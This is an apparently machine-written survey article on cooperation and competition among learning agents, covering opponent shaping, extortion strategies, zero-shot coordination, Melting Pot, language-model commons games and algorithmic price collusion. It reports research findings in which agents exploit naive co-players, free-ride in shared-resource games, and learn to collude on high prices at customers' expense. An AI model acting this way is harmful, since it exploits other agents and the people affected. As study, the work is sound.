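# Cooperation and competition among learning agents, including opponent shaping and zero-shot coordination

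## Games, learning agents and the two problems they face

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in the same environment. The agents may be programs that play cards, set prices or drive cars, and their interests may coincide, conflict or partly overlap. The field takes its learning methods from reinforcement learning, which began with single agents, and much of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of its difficulties arise because the best behaviour for an agent depends on how the others behave, which changes as they learn.

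In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into action probabilities. The policy can be a short table in a simple game, but it is usually a neural network in a complicated one. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

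Policy-gradient methods improve the policy in small steps. Write θ¹ for the adjustable numbers in agent 1's policy, θ² for those in agent 2's, and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for the return agent 1 can expect when the two policies meet. Agent 1 then updates its policy by

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²)

where δ is the step size and ∇V¹, the gradient with respect to θ¹, is the direction in which V¹ rises fastest. An agent seldom knows V¹ exactly, so it plays many episodes and estimates the gradient from them. Actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable, and the rest less so. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that follows this rule and nothing else a naive learner. The other agent's numbers θ² do appear in the formula, but the naive learner treats them as a fixed part of the world, like the walls of a room.

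### Three kinds of game

What learning leads to depends heavily on how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is the smallest example: two players each show a coin, the row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. (Each cell gives the row player's reward first.)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
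| Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a two-action version in which the players only have to make the same choice.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Games between pure cooperation and pure competition are general-sum games. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of two friends choosing a concert. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together than apart.

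| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. The other two games each have two equilibria in which the players reliably meet, plus a third in which both randomise and often fail to meet. In the concert game, the friends also prefer different equilibria.

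### Where self-play is enough

Self-play means training a policy against copies of itself. It needs no human data or outside opponents, and it produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. The minimax theorem also supports its use in two-player zero-sum games. As *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) explains, every finite game of this kind has a value V. The row player has an equilibrium policy that earns at least V on average whatever the column player does, and the column player has one that keeps the row player's average at or below V.

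An equilibrium policy is therefore safe against any opponent, and it does not matter which equilibrium a player has learned. Suppose one training run ends with the pair of policies (x, y) and another with (x′, y′). If x plays against y′, then x guarantees at least V and y′ concedes at most V, so the result is exactly V. Neither player needs to know how the other trained, or to adapt to it. Mistakes by the opponent can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) includes a small game tree in which a program plays safe for an expected 3 points and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In a companion example where the two share one reward, the program chooses the branch worth 8, the human makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

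The theorem is about equilibria, but a learning algorithm still has to find one. Naive learners fail to do this even in matching pennies. If the column player leans towards heads, the row player learns heads; the column player then learns tails, the row player follows, and the cycle repeats. None of the 50 runs that Foerster and colleagues made with exact gradients ended at the 50/50 equilibrium. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a convergence guarantee for zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, and warns that self-play can cycle in games with hidden cards. However, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022), principled self-play algorithms can in theory solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, including poker. No-regret algorithms are one such family. They ensure that, over a long run, no single fixed choice would have done better on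 average than the agent's actual play.

The guarantee does not hold outside this class. In the a-or-b game, one training run may settle on a and another on b. Each policy is optimal with the partner it trained with, but if the row player from one run is paired with the column player from the other, both get nothing. MacQueen and Wright define a policy's vulnerability as its payoff in training minus its payoff against the worst new co-players it might meet. Here the vulnerability is 1, the policy's entire training payoff.

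Adding a third player is enough to break the guarantee, even if the rewards still add up to a constant. In a game that Hughes and colleagues call Matching, three players each pick one of two actions. If all three agree, each gets ⅓; otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get ½ each. Suppose one player always picks the same action. The other two would do best if both chose the opposite action, but a player who does so alone gets nothing. Pairs of gradient learners ended up copying the fixed player, for ⅓ each, from every starting point except the optimum itself. Of 1,000 randomly drawn three-player games of this symmetric type, 54% contained a comparable trap.

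Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe and need allies to make progress, shows the same thing in a full-scale game. The self-play program in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, one copy among agents modelled on human play did no better than average, while one human-like agent among copies of the program lost by a wide margin. The program had found a different equilibrium from the one people play. Multiplayer poker is the standard counterexample, since self-play programs have beaten professionals at it without the guarantee that holds for two-player contests. In MacQueen and Wright's experiments on Leduc poker, a miniature version, play stayed close to a set of separate two-player contests, where that guarantee nearly holds, which may explain the programs' success.

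### A moving target and too many equilibria

These failures stem from two problems, which *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) identifies as the main obstacles in general-sum games. The first is non-stationarity. An agent's expected return depends on its co-players' current policies, which change with every update the co-players make. The environment therefore keeps changing from the agent's perspective, and an update that was right when computed may soon be wrong. Training all agents together with shared information avoids the problem, but it usually requires too many resources, and it is impossible if different developers build the agents separately.

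The other players' behaviour also changes partly in response to the agent, because they learn from its actions. The agent can use this. In the concert game, suppose the friend who prefers Stravinsky never chooses Bach. The other friend, learning from experience, never gets a reward for choosing Bach and settles on Stravinsky. This is opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour or learning updates to influence how a co-player learns. "Opponent" is the customary word here for any co-player, friendly or not. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes shaping as a best response to the opponent's learning algorithm rather than to its policy.

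The other problem is equilibrium selection. Even if learning converges, it may converge to a bad equilibrium, because most non-trivial games have infinitely many Nash equilibria and some of them are terrible. This can happen even when the players have no conflict of interest. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes an equilibrium of cooperative games with hidden information in which nobody sends useful signals because nobody would act on them, and nobody attends to signals because they carry no information. No player can fix this alone, and such equilibria are hard to escape with algorithms that train each agent independently.

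### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test for both problems is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The story about prisoners and sentences came afterwards from Albert Tucker, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs:

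| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It yields 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. So both defect and get −2, although both could have had −1. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Hughes and colleagues distinguish two motives that can produce such a dilemma. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited while cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, whereas their Matching game involves only fear.

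In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The same is true over any known number of rounds, because players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation becomes possible when the players cannot foresee the end, and *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* treats this as the starting point for the literature on repeated play. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the rounds continue indefinitely, and the discount factor γ measures how much future payoffs count.

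Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this longer game, because against a co-player that always defects, cooperating in any round turns a −2 into a −3 and brings no later benefit. But the longer game can also have cooperative equilibria. Tit-for-tat is the policy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the co-player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate for ever and each get −1 per round. If one of them defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gets 0 in that round and −3 in the next, when the other retaliates, and then play returns to normal. Over those two rounds it gets 0 − 3γ, compared with −1 − γ for cooperating, so defecting is better only if γ is below ½. The same condition applies to defecting for ever or in every second round. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore also an equilibrium when γ is at least ½, and each player loses half as much as under mutual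 defection.

Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96, far above that threshold, and found that naive learners still learn to defect. A cooperative equilibrium exists at this value of γ, so heavy discounting of future rewards cannot explain why the learners fail to reach it.

### Memory-one policies and extortion

Both of these policies depend only on the previous round. A memory-one policy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. In the table, CD means that the player cooperated and its co-player defected.

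| Policy | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | any | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 |

Many experiments use memory-one policies because five numbers per player are few enough for researchers to calculate the returns of any pair of policies exactly. This restriction is also less limiting than it may seem. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a longer memory brings no advantage against a memory-one player, because some memory-one policy would produce the same scores as any policy with a longer memory.

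Their main discovery was the kind of policy in the last row. Until then most people had assumed that no simple policy could force an unfair split on a co-player. Press and Dyson found policies that do, and derived them with determinants, though there is a shorter way to see why they work. Call the players X and Y. In a long game, X cooperates in the next round as often, on average, as in the present one. So if we take X's probability of cooperating after each result, subtract 1 if X cooperated in that result, and average over all rounds, the answer must be zero. X is free to choose its four probabilities, and can choose them so that these differences are proportional to

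(X's payoff + 2) − 3 × (Y's payoff + 2)

for each of the four results, where −2 is the payoff of mutual defection. With the payoffs above, the expression equals −2 after CC, −7 after CD, 5 after DC and 0 after DD. Dividing by 7 and adding back the 1s gives the probabilities in the table. Since the differences average to zero, so does the expression, and that fixes a relation between the long-run scores:

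(X's score + 2) = 3 × (Y's score + 2)

Whatever policy Y follows, X's gain over mutual defection is three times Y's. If Y always defects, both get −2. Y's best response is to always cooperate, which gives Y −11/7 (about −1.57) and X −5/7 (about −0.71). X then does better than the −1 it would get if both always cooperated. X can set a factor higher than 3, but the higher the factor, the less reason Y has to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the same recipe gives tit-for-tat, and both players gain equally.

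Extortion works best on a co-player that only adjusts its policy to increase its own reward. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortioner with factor 5, in ten versions that differed in how easily the player could change each part of its policy. The player reached full cooperation in all ten, but they did not prove that this always happens. A player who recognizes the extortion can instead refuse to give in, accepting a loss in the hope that the extortioner will relent. Two extortioners do badly against each other because they eventually reach mutual defection, after which neither cooperates. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer policies. More than half of the extortioners averaged above the mutual-cooperation payoff. Extortion did better than more generous policies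 when the sessions were long and the subjects knew that they were playing a machine.

This result suggests that an agent that learns to influence others may learn to exploit them, since a naive learner is close to the ideal victim. But the same kind of pressure, applied with a factor of 1, makes cooperation a selfish learner's best choice and keeps the outcome fair.

### Partners who have never met

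Agents in shared-reward games have no reason to extort each other, but they can still fail to coordinate, as the a-or-b game shows. Choosing a rather than b is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if everyone follows it, and separate training runs may arrive at different conventions. To detect this, researchers compare a policy's self-play score, measured with the partners it trained with, to its cross-play score, measured with policies from other runs. If the runs use the same method and differ only in their random seed, this is inter-seed cross-play. Suppose each run of some method settles on a or b with equal chance. Its self-play score is 1, the maximum, but its average cross-play score is ½, the same as choosing at random. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also use cross-play as an inexpensive substitute for tests with people,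 reasoning that an agent that cannot work with another run of its own method is unlikely to work with a human.

There are two standard ways to pose the problem of the unfamiliar partner. The older is ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can collaborate efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met. They compare this agent to a footballer who joins a pick-up game abroad, shares no language with the other players, and works out during play whether the team needs a defender or a striker. To compare two candidate agents, they propose drawing a competent team from a pool, removing one member at random, and letting each candidate in turn take that member's place. The candidate with the higher total score after many tasks is the better ad hoc team player. The teammates are taken as given and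 may be old programs that nobody can change any more, so the newcomer has to do all the adapting.

Hu and colleagues defined zero-shot coordination as cooperation between independently trained agents that meet for the first time. Several designers each build an agent for the same game. They may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on the resulting policies, and the agents then play together once. Cars from different manufacturers that meet at a junction are in roughly this position.

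An ad hoc teammate typically learns about the others during the interaction, while in pure zero-shot coordination there is no time to learn and the trained policy has to work as it is. An ad hoc teammate must also cope with any competent partner, including one that wasn't designed to work with strangers, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner's designer was solving the same problem. This assumption makes the task a good deal easier, because designers can look for a training method that works if everyone uses it. Such a method is of little help to an agent whose teammates weren't trained with it.

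Two games have become the usual tests. In Hanabi, as Bard and colleagues describe it, two to five players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to build five colour stacks from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player spends one of eight shared tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank, discards a card to recover a token, or plays a card. The third wrong play ends the game.

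Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other, and in one, a counter separates them so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.

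## Self-interested learners in shared-resource games, from Gathering to Melting Pot

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes a single move, as easy to make as defecting. By contrast, crews preserving a fishery must limit their catch for months, can do so to varying degrees, and see only some of what other crews do. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore moved social dilemmas from payoff tables into small video games played on a grid. Their agents had to learn whether to cooperate or defect, and also how to do either.

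A payoff table shows at a glance whether a game is a social dilemma. Write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma if

- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other is no better than cooperating;
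- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

A video game has no such table, because its players can follow any of a vast number of policies. Leibo and colleagues build one by experiment. They choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and count policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above a higher threshold as defecting. They then pair policies from the two groups in all four combinations and average the returns. If the four averages satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. This result depends on the two groups of policies, and so partly on which behaviour the researchers chose to measure.

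### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a picked apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so their only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples.

Both players were naive learners, and each had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the return from every available action. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed player stayed out of the game, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and were fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful and removals were short. When the researchers paired policies of the two kinds, most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas had the payoffs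 of a prisoner's dilemma. A player who removes its rival gets all the apples, which gives it a greed motive for aggression. There is also a fear motive, because two aggressive players take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Raising the group bonus or widening the radius led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Some met first and then hunted together, and others found the prey and waited for their partner. Wolfpack, too, had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in some settings.

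The researchers then left the games alone and changed the learners.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | more | less |
| Higher discount factor (future counts more) | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | less | less |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because a larger network makes the harder behaviour learnable, which is aggression in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other player, but an aggressive player has to hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to watch only the prey, while a cooperative one has to coordinate with its partner. A payoff table could not predict this difference, since both games can have the same table. Whether more capable learners cooperate more therefore depends on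 the game.

In Gathering, agents that value the future are more likely to learn aggression, because aiming the beam takes time now but brings extra apples later. This effect of the discount factor is surprising after the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation becomes possible only if players care enough about the future. When apples were very plentiful, even agents that valued the future stayed peaceful, because one player could not have picked them all anyway.

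### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games for larger groups, Harvest and Cleanup, have since become standard. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each player is tempted to take too much from a shared stock. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which each player is tempted to leave the work to others. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact rules for five players.

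In Harvest, each apple is worth 1 point, and an empty spot regrows its apple at a rate that depends on how many apples are left within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a patch that loses its last apple is gone for the rest of the game. A player alone on the map would do well to leave that apple, but with four others around, someone else will probably take it and the patch will be lost anyway. Each player therefore does better by taking it, and the same reasoning applies earlier, when the patch is only thinning.

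Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* and trained twelve independent learners to play it. For about 900 episodes, the learners wandered around, picked the apples they came across and collected nearly as many as they ever would. As they became more efficient at harvesting, they began to strip the map about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. A single agent on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably.

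The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500. Players in this version have a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, and the agents learned to use it on each other, so fewer of them were picking at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. Without the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. When only one of the twelve agents had it, that agent guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. Selfish learners can therefore preserve a resource by excluding each other from it rather than by restraint, but results were more unequal on maps that made exclusion easier.

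Cleanup has an apple field and, some distance away, a river that supplies it with water. On each step, waste appears in the river with probability one half, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that point, so no player can earn anything until somebody cleans the river.

An agent cleaning the river earns nothing while it works, and the apples its work produces appear in the field, where the others are waiting. Once enough agents are cleaning, any one of them would earn more by leaving for the field. If they all learn this, the river fills with pollution and everyone gets zero. Even an agent with the field to itself would have difficulty learning to clean, because the reward arrives many steps later and a trial-and-error learner has trouble connecting the two. Reinforcement learning researchers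 call this the credit assignment problem.

To check that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues plotted one player's reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of cooperators among the other four. They created cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples in thin patches, and defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. Individuals got more reward by defecting, but players got more when all cooperated than when all defected. Standard learners failed in both games, even though players could fine one another (a fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target).

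### Changing the rewards

One remedy is to give the agents something besides their own apples to care about. Hughes and colleagues took a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money to make a result fairer. On each step, agent i learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

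where rᵢ is the reward from the game, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the other players j. The quantity e is a running total of a player's recent rewards that fades with time. It is needed because players rarely pick apples on the same step. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, and the β term is a penalty for having more. The researchers loosely call them envy and guilt.

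The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five players has a running total of 4 and the others have 0, an envious agent among the other four loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points on that step. A guilty agent in the lead loses only 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 points, but the loss recurs for as long as the agent stays ahead.

Guilt worked in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents had two consistent cleaners and a high total return. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining the others as they over-picked. The group lost a large part of its reward to these fines. In both games the benefit disappeared when the guilt or envy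 penalty was delayed, which suggests that the penalty works mainly by turning a distant harm into an immediate one.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. After each action, agent k works out how agent j would have behaved had k acted differently. Averaging over those alternatives gives j's behaviour as it would look to someone who didn't know what k had done. The influence reward is the distance between this average and j's actual action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

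influence of k on j = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) · log [ p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ) ]

The sum runs over j's possible actions. Suppose j heads for the apple field with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, and k is equally likely to do either. The average probability that j heads for the field is then 0.5, and k's influence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If j ignores k, the influence is zero.

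In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when going for an apple and to stand still otherwise. The others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a small test game, an agent could free another from a box or keep eating. Ordinary learners never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes.

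Jaques and colleagues compared the group's total reward across methods:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

No method ranks first in both games. The version in the last row is the most realistic because each agent predicts the others' behavior from their visible actions, whereas the version that ranked first in Harvest needs access to the other agents' policies during training. The influence figures come from the best settings found in a search and exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Such runs score very well because the stock is easier to preserve with one fewer harvester.

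A simpler idea is to reward every agent for the whole group's apples. This raised the total in both games, but the results were very unequal. In every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent ended with nothing.

All these agents cooperate because a designer changed their rewards. They are no longer purely self-interested, so their success doesn't explain how self-interested agents could come to cooperate, and their cooperation may break down when they play with agents that are still self-interested. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required nearly the whole group to have the guilt term. A selfish newcomer could stay in the field while the others cleaned.

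They argue that pure selfishness is a poor model of people. When experimental subjects decide how much of a sum to give an anonymous stranger, most give between 10% and 50%. Envious agents are also less open to exploitation, because one of them can police a whole group in Harvest and so hardly depends on the others' goodwill. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others in harmful ways through its actions, but argue that messages are safer, because the listener's actions are trained only on its own game reward and it can ignore messages that don't help. The agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

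This defence is good enough for a designer who controls every agent. It is weak where the agents have different owners, because each owner gains by sending a selfish agent into a guilty group. There, cooperation has to benefit each agent under its original reward. Opponent shaping tries to achieve this by changing how agents learn, and Meulemans and colleagues later did so in CleanUp-lite, a reduced version of the game.

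### Melting Pot

Testing an agent only with the agents it trained with can't show whether it is exploitable. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test suite to address this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They give the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

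Developers can train a population of agents in a game, called the substrate, for as long as they like. The suite then tests some of these agents in the same game with bots they have never played with. Each combination of game and bots is called a scenario. In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots, while in visitor mode they are the minority and have to fit in with how the bots behave. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what happens when all players behave as it does. The agents cannot learn during the test. Their score is their own average return, on a scale that usually runs from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent trained directly on the scenario.

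The bots are trained networks, some with simple scripts on top, so new tests take little work to produce. One Cleanup bot, for instance, cleans only while others are cleaning. The first release had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. The second, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), had over 50 games and over 250 scenarios.

Tests on the suite produced mixed evidence in the dispute about altered rewards. On average, prosocial agents, which were trained on the group's reward, did worse than selfish ones. In the suite's Stag Hunt game, where cooperating is risky, some prosocial agents matched the selfish agents in training but scored close to random with strangers, because they had trained only with cooperators and defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, prosocial agents were the only ones to do significantly better than random. They also usually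 left the bots around them better off. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent will have to be selfish or prosocial depending on the situation.

Most of the scores left plenty of room for improvement. In the second release, all the tested methods stayed close to random in several groups of games, including a version of Overcooked. In one of its scenarios a random agent beat all the trained ones, because it kept out of the way of competent bots while they interfered. The numbers need some care, too. In Coins, a two-player dilemma, the trained agents appear to do well only because random play is disastrous there, and Agapiou and colleagues report that none of them had learned to cooperate. The ranking of the three basic algorithms also changed completely between releases. The simplest went from last to first, most likely because it had gained a component that rescales rewards, so small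 differences between methods on this suite mean little. (Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, has since been tried on the suite's version of Harvest.)

A public contest based on the suite was held in 2023, with four games including Cleanup and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it drew over 600 participants. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios that none of them had seen in full, and eight of them beat the best earlier baseline.

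The winning team used no learning. It wrote separate rules for each game, including a pathfinding routine and a way to tell its own agents from the bots, and refined the rules by watching where they failed. This approach could win because the scoring counted only the returns of a team's own agents, and teams that scored well often left the bots badly off. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same team eliminated the only outsider and then divided the territory between them. The top two teams ranked high because of a few games and did very poorly in others. Trivedi and colleagues had expected that learned policies would not exploit the difference between insiders and outsiders, and had not considered hand-written ones. They recommend scoring each game separately and using several measures of welfare.

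Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the same results in more detail in *Beyond the high score*. They estimated how likely each entry was to have particular cooperative abilities, such as reciprocity or following a convention, from its scores in scenarios labelled with the abilities they require. The top entries did better than the others mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries were stronger in reciprocity and convention-following. The estimates for single abilities are rough because some labels apply to only a few scenarios, but they agree with the organisers' finding that a high score in this contest was poor evidence of cooperation.

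### Language models and a shared fishery

The organisers moved to language models for the next contest, in 2024. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), entrants did not know which situations their agents would face, and each agent had to work out what counted as cooperation during the interaction.

A language model can learn from reading and discussing the rules that apples run out, without playing thousands of episodes. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether this is enough to preserve a shared resource, using GovSim, a commons dilemma played by language-model agents. The agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river, decide privately how much to take, and talk between rounds.

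*Theory of Scene* (2026) calculates how much agents can harvest without depleting a lake that holds at most 100 units. After each harvest the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. A game lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents can take 10 units each in every round, because the 50 left double to 100. If each takes 11, the stock at the start of each round falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. Each agent ends with 39 units instead of at least 120.

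Only a small fraction of the 2024 models kept the resource going, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. GovSim also has an optional hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as the agent is about to take. This hint is much like Melting Pot's test with copies of one agent.

If poor reasoning was the cause, better reasoners should do better, and in part they do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports in its survey of earlier work that agents Nguyen and colleagues (2025) equipped to explicitly consider future consequences managed common resources more sustainably than short-sighted ones. But the survey also covers SanctSim, a 2025 public goods game in which agents can give up some of their payoff to punish free-riders. There, models built for reasoning avoided that loss and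 free-rode more often than other models, and everyone earned less. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly concludes from such experiments that models that reason better are not reliably more cooperative, and that capable models sometimes fail to coordinate even when doing so would not reduce their payoff. This resembles the effect of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack. Better reasoning helps when agents need to work out how to preserve the stock, but it can also make them better at free-riding, which can leave the group worse off.

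Some recent tests also use fairly old models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim in three- and five-agent groups with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

Another approach lets the agents make their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) introduces a version of GovSim in which five agents can fine excessive catches, transfer fish between agents, or expel a member. When fish were abundant, all five agents survived 22.5 percentage points more often with self-government. This advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five. Giving the models more time to reason recovered part of it, as did starting the group with a store of fish.

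## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Selfish learners did badly as a group in Harvest and Cleanup, but similar learners in simulated markets do well as a group by charging customers higher prices. Two sellers of competing products face a social dilemma because both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices up by punishing price cuts and rewarding a return to high prices. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements to do this, so it largely misses programs that learn to collude on their own without exchanging messages.

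The best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had pairs of simple learning programs set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of periods.

### Two sellers and a table of values

Each seller makes one product at a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, both set their prices at the same moment, and seller i sells

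qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

units, for a profit of (pᵢ − 1) · qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying neither product. The cheaper seller sells more, but the other keeps some customers because the products differ. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.473, while a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.925. The programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

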